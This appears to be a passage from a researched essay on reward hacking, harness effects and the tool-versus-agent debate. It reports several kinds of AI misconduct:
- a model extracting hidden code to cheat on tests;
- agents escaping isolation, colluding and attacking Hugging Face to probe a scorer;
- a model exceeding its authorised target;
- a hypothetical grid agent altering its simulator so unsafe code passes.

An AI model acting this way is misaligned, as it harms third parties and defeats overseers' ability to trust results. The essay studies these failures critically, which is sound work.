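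Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims a score of 99.95 percent for Claude Opus 5, whose official score is 30.16 percent. ARC Prize has shown that software can score 100 percent on the public games just by replaying human moves, and it warns against treating self-reported scores as evidence of progress towards AGI.

*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) reports a more controlled comparison with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Rodionov changed one instruction to encourage the agent to stop and report when it ran into difficulty. A script then resumed the conversation with a reminder of the goal. This raised the average ARC-AGI-3 score by 1.4 to 7.3 points, depending on the model and reasoning effort. It also helped in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but made no consistent difference on command-line tasks.

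An agent designed for ARC-AGI-3 still did better. Rodionov closed 34 to 60 percent of that gap by having a script restart the game whenever the agent lost. The agent's instructions already included the rule about restarting, so the script added no information and only enforced the rule. A harness can evidently enforce some rules that a model doesn't reliably follow. However, these gains required more tokens, and the experiments can't separate the effect of better organisation from that of additional computation.

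Across a wider range of tasks, the model often matters more than the harness. Rodionov cites a study by Bandel and colleagues that combined five models with five kinds of agent on six benchmarks. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation than the design of the agent.

The same pattern may hold for cheating. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in its ReAct harness and found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested there. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that Sol completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR considers neither number robust. Since the harness was the same for all these models, the higher rate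 of cheating probably reflects something about Sol. METR adds that the prompts in a harness can also affect how often a model cheats.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which many tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" and less by a wish to steal answers. The agents' instructions allowed only one way of solving each task, and the agents believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by other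 means. OpenAI ran no such check, and answers the agents had already worked out would have earned full marks. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and it expects its account to contain some errors.

This is difficult to explain by the harness alone. In AlphaEvolve, the evaluator's scores steered the search towards loopholes. But the ExploitGym agents were trying to satisfy a check that didn't exist, so feedback from the real scorer can't have led them to it. They must already have had a tendency to think about scorers, most likely from training.

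About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, describes this model as "trained to be highly persistent and diligent in its work". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that during a training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code, and training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the incident, after which it delayed some of its largest training runs. This explanation is plausible but untested, because METR did not investigate the role of training and nobody has published a comparison with a model trained without those rewards.

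The agents' tasks and budgets mattered too. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. As in the calculation with 30 attempts, an agent that can't pass honestly can pass only by finding a loophole. Some agents also had budgets that let them continue for days. A less persistent model might have given up under the same conditions, and a small budget would have given even this model little time to do harm.

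OpenAI has since tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. If this holds up, training can reduce the tendency as well as create it. But the result comes from a single test that OpenAI designed in response to this incident, and it doesn't establish how Astra behaves elsewhere.

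### Ability and aims

Comparing harnesses helps show whether a low score reflects a lack of ability. Astra scored higher than 62.7 percent when its harness gave it better memory, so the lower score didn't reflect the limit of the model's ability. An evaluator who tests for dangerous abilities with only a minimal harness may likewise conclude that a model can't do something that a customer's software will later enable it to do.

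The comparison shows much less about what a model is aiming at, because the two harnesses differ in what the model can remember and the games offer few chances to do anything except play. Changing the goal, as in the experiment suggested for agent loops, would be more informative. Researchers could delete the sentence about winning from the prompt, or ask Astra to stay on the first level for as long as possible, and see whether it still tried to finish the games.

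The boundary between model and harness can also shift, because a model can write much of the scaffold that a programmer would otherwise supply. In a further test by ARC Prize, Astra could run code, and it wrote its own search algorithms, planners and game simulators. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. Training also affects how much a harness can help. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, so the Standard harness removed something Astra had learned to rely on. Part of the 37-point gain from the Provider Adapter therefore comes from training, even though only the software changed.

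## The 2026 theorem on fixed outcome objectives and catastrophe

In the earlier cases, flawed scores mostly led to wrong answers, useless mathematical functions and code that passed its tests without working properly. In March 2026, Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy proved that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent pursuing a fixed score in a complicated world causes a catastrophe unless the score contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. They also proved that an agent with limited capability can do some good with a score that contains very little of this information.

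Most known cases of reward hacking did little harm, and developers could usually correct the score once they noticed the problem. The three researchers accept this but doubt the pattern will hold for very capable agents, because there are too many possible failures to find and exclude in advance.

### Outcomes, policies and rewards

In their model, an *outcome* is the whole sequence of observations that follows once the agent starts work. A *policy* is a complete rule for how the agent behaves, and the *environment* determines how likely each outcome is under each policy. The true reward says how good an outcome is by the designer's preferences. The agent instead maximizes a proxy reward, which the designer fixes in advance. It knows the environment, considers every possible policy and picks the one with the highest value of

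sum over all outcomes of P(outcome | policy) × proxy reward of the outcome

The theorem is about *consequentialist* objectives like this one, which score what happens. A *deontological* objective scores the action itself. Imitation, for example, rewards an agent for doing what a person would have done in the same situation, whatever the consequences. Training a model to predict the next word is deontological in this sense. In the refund example, a reward model that scores the drafts is scoring actions, while a check of the customer's bank account scores an outcome.

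### Catastrophe on a power grid

One of the paper's examples is a coding agent that works on power grid software. Its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes regular simulation tests of performance and risk. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore loosens the thresholds and changes the simulator so that the code still passes. This increases both the proxy reward and the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

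The definition of catastrophe uses two baselines. The first is the performance of the best *uninformed policy*, a policy chosen without specific information about the designer's preferences. Leaving the grid's code alone might be such a policy, and it does fairly well because engineers have spent decades making the grid work.

The second baseline is the performance of a fully capable agent that maximizes an *uninformed reward*, a goal that contains no information about the designer's preferences. The goal could be to produce an arbitrary pattern in the grid's logs. The agent might have to take over much of the grid to do this, and it would have no reason to keep supplying power. The researchers expect this agent to perform far worse than the first baseline.

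The paper then sets a safety threshold between the two baselines and calls any performance below it catastrophic. Performance here is an average over everything the designer is uncertain about, so the theorem doesn't predict how any single run will end.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

Let s be the safety threshold and b the performance of the agent with the uninformed reward, on a scale where the true reward is never above 1. Let p be the *attainability* of outcomes. This is the probability that a capable agent could bring about one particular outcome if it tried, averaged over all the environments the designer considers possible. If outcomes differ in attainability, p is the highest value. An agent that performs at least as well as s must then have a proxy reward with

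information about the true reward, in bits ≥ (1/p) × D(s ‖ b)

where D is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities s and b:

D(s ‖ b) = s log₂(s/b) + (1 − s) log₂((1 − s)/(1 − b))

This form applies when the true reward is never negative. The theorem also covers negative rewards if half the standard deviation of the true reward at the second baseline is added to b.

The proof needs several further conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing one reward gives no information about another. The range of results that policies can achieve must not depend on which outcomes are good. The proxy must give no information about the environment beyond what the true reward gives.

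A small invented example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in eight is safe, and four equally likely environments each make a different quarter of the outcomes attainable. The agent knows which environment it is in, but the designer didn't know this when writing the proxy. The agent pursues the highest-scoring outcome it can reach, so safety is guaranteed only if the highest-scoring outcome in each quarter is safe. Identifying one safe outcome takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so the proxy needs 12 bits for all four quarters. The formula gives the same answer with p = 1/4, s = 1 and b = 1/8.

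With a proxy that contains none of this information, the agent reaches a safe outcome only one time in eight. This is true even if 99 percent of policies are safe, because the agent searches for the policy that leads to the outcome its proxy ranks highest, rather than picking one at random. The danger in this model therefore comes from the agent's competence at finding that policy.

### Is the required information really out of reach?

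The researchers suggest that specifying a single outcome for the grid agent might take terabytes, because an outcome includes years of prompts, data and logs. Each exact outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, so the proxy would need something like a contingency plan covering millions or billions of safe outcomes, which is more information than any designer could supply.

This estimate is probably too high, because the theorem only requires the proxy to pick out safe outcomes, not to specify outcomes exactly. The number of bits this takes depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a million is safe and the threshold is 0.9, D is about 17.5 bits. If each outcome is also attainable in only one environment in a billion, the proxy needs 17.5 billion bits, or about 2.2 gigabytes. For comparison, the 6-billion-parameter reward model that scored the answers in OpenAI's 2022 experiments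 takes up about 12 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

A model that size could hold the information but might not contain it. The 90,000 comparisons used to train the proxies in those experiments supplied at most 90,000 bits. Pretraining text also contains a lot of information about what people want, but nobody has measured how much of it ends up in a reward model. For the formula to give terabytes per outcome, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion. They might be that rare among all possible strings of log entries, since nearly all of those are gibberish, but no real agent could bring most of those strings about.

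The assumption that rewards are independent is a bigger problem, because real preferences follow patterns. A reward model that has learned that blackouts are bad doesn't need a separate entry for each blackout. The paper's second theorem addresses this by sorting outcomes into groups. All outcomes in a group have the same reward, and different groups have independent rewards. The formula is unchanged, except that p is now the probability that a capable agent can reach some outcome in a given group.

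The paper argues that grouping similar outcomes hardly reduces the requirement, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is, the group is no easier to reach than a single outcome. This assumption may be reasonable for small groups, but it is implausible for large ones, such as all the outcomes in which the grid runs normally for a year and nobody gets hurt. The exact logs depend on the weather, so almost none of these outcomes is attainable in any particular year, but in nearly every year a competent operator can reach one of them. For groups like this, p is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks from billions of bits to about 17.5.

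The theorem proves that catastrophe follows if human preferences are complicated enough and hard enough to generalize, but it doesn't establish that they are. Meeting the bound is also necessary but not sufficient for avoiding catastrophe, because a proxy that contains enough bits can still fail if they are the wrong ones.

### A revised definition of catastrophe

The clearest published objection to the definition of catastrophe comes from the researchers themselves. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call a baseline based on an unrelated goal "problematic", though they had used one in an early version of the March paper. Its validity depends on what a highly competent agent with such a goal would achieve, which isn't obvious. If catastrophe means ending up about as badly off as such an agent would leave us, the definition makes sense only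 once somebody has shown that such agents do great harm.

The new definition also has two reference values. *Baseline value* is the performance if nobody deploys an agent at all. *Orthogonal value* is the performance of a sequence of states that has nothing to do with human preferences. To make this exact, the sequence comes from the simplest possible probability distribution, which is the one that the shortest computer program can describe. For any η between 0 and 1, performance is η-catastrophic if it is at most

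η × orthogonal value + (1 − η) × baseline value

A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the baseline value, which is bad but not catastrophic. In one example, a person gradually moves the state of a small grid world towards a favourite cell. The baseline value is 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state the person has already reached and 3.7 from expected further improvement. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has lost half of the baseline value and its performance is 0.5-catastrophic.

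Marklund and colleagues use Minecraft to argue that orthogonal value is bad enough to be called catastrophic. Suppose a player has spent a long time building a city in a world of a billion blocks. A random arrangement of the blocks would almost certainly contain no city, but it would also be very unlikely to contain anything the player hates, such as a city of giant spiders. The researchers want a reference value better than the worst case because they are concerned with agents that destroy things while pursuing something else, not agents that set out to cause harm. The argument is informal and depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the shortest program describes the perfect city, though the researchers consider such languages pathological.

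The new definition doesn't undermine the March theorem. When rewards are independent draws from one distribution, every outcome chosen without information about preferences has the same expected reward, whether a powerful agent or a short program chose it, so the two lower reference values are equal. In the real world, rewards follow patterns and the two values can differ. Showing that an agent with an unrelated goal does harm there requires a separate argument.

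### What limited capability makes possible

The March paper also contains a positive result, which the researchers call *Goldilocks' law*. Let P₀ be an even mixture of the best uninformed policies. A limited agent chooses a policy with probability proportional to

P₀(policy) × e^(λ × expected proxy reward of the policy)

When λ is zero, the agent behaves like the uninformed mixture. As λ grows, it puts more of its weight on the policies with the highest proxy scores. Soft best-of-n applies weights of the same form to n sampled answers. An agent with "limited capability" in this sense stays close to P₀ but still knows the environment perfectly.

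The theorem says that for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy containing no more than that amount and a positive λ with which the agent beats the best uninformed policy. The proof uses a proxy equal to k times the true reward plus random noise. As λ first rises above zero, the agent's true performance increases at a rate of

k × average variance of true performance among the policies in P₀

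This is positive whenever some of those policies are better than others. When k is very small, the proxy is almost pure noise and contains almost no information, but the rate is still above zero.

This is only an existence result. It doesn't establish how large the gain is, how to find λ, or whether a developer's actual proxy would work. The noise in the proof is unrelated to the true reward, but a real proxy can have systematic errors. Even slight selection can then do harm, as it did in some of the hedging experiments.

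The paper notes that developers already limit capability by keeping a trained model close to its base model or by stopping training early, but both methods also limit how useful a system can be. It suggests instead updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer could comment on what the agent does, and the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The theorem doesn't apply to a proxy that changes like this.

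### Where best-of-n falls between the extremes

The theorem doesn't cover best-of-n, so its position between the two baselines has to be inferred. With n = 1, the wrapper returns an ordinary output of the model. If the model is a predictor, that output is much like the result of an uninformed policy. As n grows, the wrapper moves towards the highest-scoring output the model could write. It may never reach the best of all policies, because it can't select something the model never proposes. For moderate n, outputs that are rare under the model also stay rare, because selection can multiply an output's probability by at most n.

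An invented version of the grid example shows how the risk can grow. Suppose 99 percent of a model's proposals leave the grid running in the same normal way, and the other 1 percent are each harmful in a different way. The scorer gives each distinct outcome a random score, unrelated to what people want. The safe proposals all lead to the same outcome, so they share one score, while each harmful proposal gets its own. If a batch contains h harmful proposals and at least one safe one, the highest-scoring proposal is harmful with probability h/(h + 1). The table gives the overall chance of a harmful result in percent. In the last column, a better scorer first rejects 99 out of 100 harmful proposals.

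| Proposals n | Scorer with no information | Scorer that rejects 99 percent of harmful proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 36.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 90.0 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 36.8 |

The first row corresponds to the uninformed policy, and the bottom of the middle column is close to the case of an agent with an uninformed reward. The better scorer allows about a hundred times as many proposals at the same risk. The paper's two results follow the same pattern, since a proxy that contains more information about the true reward can support more selection. Real harmful outcomes may not get independent random scores, so the percentages mean little.

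By this reasoning, a wrapper that picks the best of 10 or 100 answers with a decent reward model is much closer to the uninformed policy than to the agent in the theorem. It also lacks that agent's knowledge of the environment. For example, a reward model that scores email drafts can't determine which ones would have large effects, so it can't select drafts on that basis.

### Search with a perfect simulator

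Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, tested selection with much better knowledge of the environment. They first trained a policy to imitate demonstrations of simulated robot tasks. At each step, their software generated 256 variations of this policy's plan, ran them in the true simulator and scored the results with a reward model trained on comparisons. It then averaged the plans, with weights that again grew exponentially with the score, and carried out the first action of the average. A temperature setting determined how strongly the search favored high-scoring plans, and at the extreme the method becomes best-of-256. Because the software could predict each plan's results exactly, any harm that selection caused with the learned scorer but not with a perfect one came from the learned scorer.

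One task was to open a drawer. The imitation policy opened it in all 10 runs. With a scorer trained on 300 human comparisons, the weakest search opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but much stronger search never opened it. The human labels agreed with the true ranking on about 97 percent of the pairs that the labeller could decide. With a perfect scorer, search scored 1,090 on the task's own measure, compared with 898 for the imitation policy.

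More information often made it possible to select harder without lowering the score, but not always. In the drawer task, hard search lowered the score from 707 to 504 with 500 comparisons from a simulated labeller, but raised it from 899 to 948 with 2,000. In a plate-sliding task, hard search still lowered the score from 977 to 319 with 2,000 comparisons.

Bakshi and Bose also worked out how much true gain a search can guarantee. Let σ be the spread of the scorer's errors across the proposals at hand. If the software picks the single best of N proposals, then in the worst case

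true gain = gain according to the scorer − σ√(N − 1)

For N = 256, the last term is about 16σ. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 256 is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, so a guaranteed gain requires a correlation of about 0.98 between the scorer and the true result. Weaker selection can guarantee some gain with any positive correlation, a result similar to Goldilocks' law. The correlation has to hold across the plans the search considers, and accuracy on held-out comparisons did not predict well whether it would.

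These results support the claim that a fixed, imperfect score can make a well-informed search perform worse than the policy it started from, but they provide little evidence about catastrophe. A robot that leaves a drawer shut does about as well as no robot, so its performance is close to the baseline value under the revised definition. The robot also has few ways to do serious damage in the drawer task.

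### What would move a wrapper towards the theorem's agent

Drawing more samples is the slowest way to approach the theorem's conditions. Best-of-n selection can make an output at most n times more likely, but selecting at each of T steps raises that limit to nᵀ, so it gets a system there much faster. So does a loop like AlphaEvolve's, which builds on its own best results. A scorer that predicts or observes consequences gives the system some of the knowledge of the environment that the theorem assumes. The system's permissions also matter, because selection can choose a harmful plan only if the system can carry it out.

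The theorem assumes a fixed proxy, which is the assumption people can most easily change. The mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve repaired their evaluators between runs, and a developer can do the same for an agent. This works only if somebody notices the problem in time and can still stop the system. An agent that runs for days against the same test is closer to the theorem's conditions than a chatbot whose developer reviews its mistakes every week.

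The model inside the wrapper may matter most. The researchers leave open whether the theorem covers a model with frozen weights, since such a model doesn't explicitly maximize anything after training. A wrapper with an outcome score adds that maximization back. If reinforcement learning has already trained the model to pursue a similar score, its ordinary outputs no longer resemble those of an uninformed policy, and the n-fold bound only limits how much further the wrapper can move them. Best-of-10 around such a model could then be closer to the theorem's agent than best-of-10,000 around a pure predictor.

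## The tool AI proposal and the argument that tools become agents

One proposal for safe AI is to keep the proposer, the scorer and the selector but have a person carry out the plan, since a plan can do no harm if nobody carries it out. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, called such a system a *tool*, and one that carries out its own plans an *agent*. The best-known objection is that tools will become agents, because users want the work done and not just described.

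### Display or execute

Karnofsky (2012) proposed tool AI in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a criticism of the organization that later became MIRI. As he describes them, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given the existing data D. The agent then executes A, while the tool displays a summary of the calculation, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions would also score well.

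Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky argued that such a program has no reason to trick anybody, because its instructions end with displaying a result. If programmers can separate calculating the best action from carrying it out, they can always write a version that only displays the result, and he thought that nearly all existing software allowed this. He therefore expected artificial general intelligence to work as a tool by default.

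A tool in this sense searches just as hard as an agent. In the refund example, it would show the customer all ten drafts with the forecast chance of payment for each, and the draft about the burned child might still be at the top. The customer provides the protection, because they can see that the draft is a lie. *Tools versus agents*, a reply to Karnofsky, describes a system that has to prevent human suffering and finds two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases and make everybody young and immortal. A person who reads both will choose the second.

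Karnofsky had already discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported the institute. In their published exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Karnofsky reduced the tool to two lines of code, one to predict the result of a hypothetical action and one to print the prediction. Tallinn replied that such a system is unstable because anybody can connect a trivial "master" program to it. His example was a program that repeatedly queries the tool for the data packets that would most reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere if sent over the internet, and then sends them. Karnofsky answered that Google Maps doesn't drive a car unless somebody connects the two, and that doing so is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person".

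Tallinn's master program is what programmers now call a scaffold. Events have supported him on this point, since Auto-GPT needed only a short loop around a model that its author could pay to use, and many people were tempted to make agents this way.

Karnofsky also answered two other objections. The first was that a tool would need to act in order to collect data. He replied that it could treat its data as fixed and recommend further collection, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved safe. The second was that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals. Karnofsky thought that a programmer that reckless would also ignore any theory of safe goals, so the remedy was security measures to stop people launching such systems. Neither answer rules out a move from tools to agents. Users could remove checks one at a time, each for a good reason,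 or somebody could build an agent deliberately.

### Yudkowsky on what the display hides

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, argued that a planning tool and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. Both have to work out what the user wants, predict the results of actions, and find good plans without checking every possibility. Karnofsky's sketch did not explain how a tool would do any of these things, and a mistake in one of them would spoil the tool's plan just as it would an agent's.

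The tool also needs a fourth part to explain the plan to the user. Yudkowsky considered this much harder than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but the recommendation came from searching a tree of billions of positions. A future system might recommend a DNA sequence that produces a cancer cure, and no person could check that the protein it encodes folds as predicted.

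A designer might respond by scoring plans higher if the user understands them. The software then selects explanations for their effect on the user, which can go wrong too. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a forum commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system replies that he will certainly die soon. It has predicted that hearing this will lead him to kill himself, which ends the disease at no cost. Scoring the accuracy of the patient's beliefs does not rule out this reply, because it may be true. If the score instead measures how good the final result is, the system can select a falsehood because it leads to a better result.

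This objection applies only if the software chooses the explanation by its effects. A fixed display, like a line on a map, does not adapt to the reader, but it works for routes because drivers already understand roads. If people can't understand a plan, the designer has to choose between a fixed display they can't judge and an explanation that selection may have distorted. Today's tools are closer to the second case because language models write fluent explanations and developers commonly train them on people's ratings.

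Yudkowsky wrote that he had tried to work out exactly what people gain by approving a machine's suggestions and had made little progress, but he did not claim that human approval is worthless.

He also denied that most software makes suggestions. Computers reallocate memory and cars change their fuel mix without user approval, and trading programs execute orders within microseconds. People notice the few programs that request their input, but for most others, requesting it would be more trouble than it is worth.

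By 2016 Karnofsky had become more worried about AI, as he explained in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*. He had once guessed that experts were unconcerned for good reasons, perhaps including the difference between tools and agents, but he gave up this guess as he got to know the field. He changed his mind about what the experts knew, which leaves open whether a tool would be safer if people kept it as a tool.

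### Review as a bottleneck

The fullest case that tool AIs won't stay tools is an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools and worth more to their users. Despite the title, this argument doesn't require tools to want anything. (The essay dates Karnofsky's post to May 2013, but Karnofsky published it on 11 May 2012.)

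The first argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule about computers. If a person's review takes a share h of the total time, and the machine's share becomes s times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

The speedup never exceeds 1/h, however large s becomes. If review takes half the time, the process can run at most twice as fast, and if it takes a tenth, at most ten times as fast.

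Suppose a machine takes 60 minutes to write a contract and a lawyer takes 60 minutes to check it. The table shows what happens as the machine improves and the lawyer doesn't.

| Machine's time in minutes | Total with review | Speed compared with the start | Further gain from dropping review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 1.00 times | 2 times |
| 6 | 66 | 1.82 times | 11 times |
| 0.6 | 60.6 | 1.98 times | 101 times |

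The last column shows the core of Gwern's argument. At the start, dropping the human review only doubles the speed of the process. Once the machine is a hundred times faster, dropping the review makes the process about a hundred times faster. Keeping the reviewer therefore means giving up a larger speedup as the tool improves, even though the reviewer works exactly as before.

Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single job can get. A firm can still finish a hundred contracts an hour by hiring a hundred lawyers, although it pays for an hour of review on each contract. It can also have lawyers check only the riskiest contract in twenty, which cuts the average review time per contract from 60 minutes to three and the average total time from 60.6 minutes to 3.6. This keeps a person involved where it matters most, provided that somebody can tell in advance which contracts are risky.

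The calculation also leaves out the cost of errors. Let c be the cost of a review, p the chance of a serious error, r the share of such errors that the reviewer catches, and L the loss from one error. Review is worth its cost if

p × r × L > c

Suppose a review costs 50 euros, the machine makes an error 1 percent of the time, and the reviewer catches 80 percent of errors. Review is then worth the money only if an error would cost more than 6,250 euros. If the machine becomes ten times as reliable, that threshold rises to 62,500 euros. For ordinary work, greater reliability therefore strengthens Gwern's case. Where an error could cost millions, a firm that counts the full loss will still keep the reviewer.

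Liability determines whether the firm counts the full loss. A firm that pays for only a tenth of the damage it causes would drop the review for any loss below 625,000 euros. In a catastrophe, no legal rule can make the firm pay more than it owns, so it will undervalue review where society needs it most. Gwern acknowledges that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

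The reviewer may also get worse at reviewing. Gwern points out that people who rely on a machine lose practice and begin to approve its answers without thinking, as drivers do with directions. His best example is *advanced chess*, in which a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

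Chess is an unusually favourable case for removing the person, because winning is all that the players want and a person has nothing to add to a machine that is better at it. With the refund email, the customer still has something to add, because he doesn't want to lie and the forecast of payment doesn't account for that. Gwern's other example, airline pilots, is weaker. Human error causes most airline accidents today, but accident records don't count the crashes that pilots prevented, and Gwern says only that the pilots' net benefit is unclear.

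YouTube's recommendation system used to predict which video a person would watch next. The company replaced this with reinforcement learning, which takes into account what recommendations lead to later. The lead researcher said in 2019 that the new system could "lead the users toward a different state", and called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years. The gain came from scoring consequences instead of predictions, and it was worth money even though it saved no human time. Amdahl's law doesn't explain it, because no person reviewed the recommendations before or after the change.

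### Choosing what to compute, look up and try

Gwern's second argument is that a system which can choose its actions will also be better at prediction. He uses "action" broadly. A neural network can choose which parts of an input to concentrate on, how long to keep computing, and what to look up in a memory or database. During training, it can also choose the examples it would learn most from. A classifier trained on 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat would learn more from extra cat photos, but a random sample will mostly give it more dogs.

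The benefit can be very large. Suppose a chemist wants to find the smallest amount of a substance, between 0 and 1 gram, that sets off a reaction. Each experiment shows only whether a given amount is enough. If the chemist always tests the middle of the remaining range, ten experiments narrow the answer to about a milligram. If the amounts are drawn at random, the remaining range after n experiments averages about 2/n grams, so the same precision takes about 2,000 experiments. Gwern cites the general result that, for problems of this kind, the number of examples needed for an error of ε falls from the order of 1/ε to that of log(1/ε).

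A system that acts can also learn about situations that its data doesn't cover. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program that beat the best human Go players, first learned to predict moves in human games. It then played against itself, which took it from professional to superhuman level. A program that only imitates people can be helpless after one bad move, because good players rarely get into such positions, so its data hardly contains them. If an imitator makes its first mistake with probability ε at each step, and then fails at every remaining step, its expected number of failures over T steps is about εT²/2. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is about 5 failures, compared with 0.1 if it could recover at once.

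These examples don't all support the same conclusion. Every language model selects which parts of its input to weight most heavily, including one that only predicts how a text continues. If that selection counts as agency, the word no longer separates a tool from a system that pursues a result in the world. Google Maps also has to select which roads to examine, and it still counts as a tool under Karnofsky's definition.

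In the chemistry example, a program can remain a tool and still get the full benefit of choosing its experiments, because it can recommend the next amount and a chemist can test it. Letting the program run the laboratory would only save the chemist's time, which is the economic argument again. Nobody could have played AlphaGo's practice games by hand, but those games took place inside a computer and affected nothing outside it. The argument that prediction requires acting in the world is therefore strongest where learning takes very many trials and nobody has a good simulator. Examples are handling unfamiliar objects with a robot arm and predicting how millions of people will respond to recommendations.

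Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, which makes it behave like a tool, so agents include all tools. He adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and must operate long enough to make up for what it loses by exploring.

The proof is mathematically correct, since the maximum over a larger set is never lower. But it compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, while customers have to choose among the agents and tools that developers have managed to train. The same argument would show that an employee who may sign any contract is at least as valuable as one who needs approval. Companies still limit who may sign because they can't be sure of hiring the best possible employee, and a bad one can do more damage with more authority.

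The proof also assumes that the score measures what people want. Suppose the best plan that a tool could display scores 8 on a proxy and has a true value of 8. If permission to act adds a plan that scores 10 but has a true value of 2, a system that maximizes the score will choose the second plan. The larger set of plans raises the proxy score and lowers the true value, as larger values of n did in the best-of-n experiments.

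Training is a further obstacle for agents. Gwern calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" and accepts that agents can need much more computation to train. Language models avoided this problem by first learning to predict text, as a tool AI would, and they gained most of their general knowledge that way. AlphaGo had also learned by prediction before it used reinforcement learning. Both cases support Gwern's claim that action improves on imitation, but they also show how much a system can learn from prediction alone.

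Even Google Maps may not be a pure tool. Gwern calls it a "secret agent" because its owner wants traffic and advertising revenue, no doubt tests changes on users, and gets data back from drivers who followed its directions. That description fits the company and its software as a combined system, much as Nextdoor and its subject-line chooser adapted together. The routing program itself still only displays the route it computes for a driver.

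### When the best plan is to build an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has described how a tool AI could recommend its own conversion into an agent. If a user asks for the best plan to reach a goal with the available resources, those resources include the AI, which may be the most capable planner the user has. For almost any goal, the best plan may then be to turn the AI into an agent with that goal, and this plan gets better as the AI becomes more capable.

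A tool that ranks plans by how well they work can recommend turning itself into an agent, even if it has no wish to become one, because agents often work well. In the kettle example, a sensible tool could recommend that the customer give it access to his email account and let it write to the shop until the money arrives, and many people would accept. The script in *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, which would have called the model repeatedly to get paperclips, is a more dangerous plan of the same type.

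Armstrong adds that the plan could be less open. A complicated plan might turn the tool into an agent as a side effect, or set things up so that people keep consulting the tool and following its advice. Gwern reports another of Armstrong's criticisms, that a summary of the plan could omit a drawback that matters to people or describe the plan in the most attractive way.

This depends on which plans the search includes and how it scores them. A route planner never recommends becoming an agent, because it only searches over routes. A designer could also exclude plans that change the AI or give it new permissions, but this may miss plans that do so indirectly. The argument also assumes that an agent would do the job better, so it isn't an independent reason to expect agents. It shows that a good enough tool would recommend an agent to its user for the reasons given in the economic argument.

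Software can move from tool to agent without any such advice. A system administrator may first write a script that lists the files it would delete. After the list has been right for a month, she lets the script delete them. Karnofsky recommended removing checks gradually in this way for data collection, and it is reasonable as long as the later cases resemble the earlier ones.

### Services, and agents with a predictor inside

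Eric Drexler argues that advanced AI need not be one general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he describes *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each do a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some of these systems develop new services. According to Gwern's summary of the book, Drexler accepts that agency has benefits and that reinforcement learning is spreading, but still expects narrow tools to win economically.

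Customers who want finished work need systems that can act within a task, which is much less than a general agent with aims of its own. Someone going to the airport, for example, needs a car that drives there and has no use for a car with long-term plans. This answers part of the economic argument that tools become agents.

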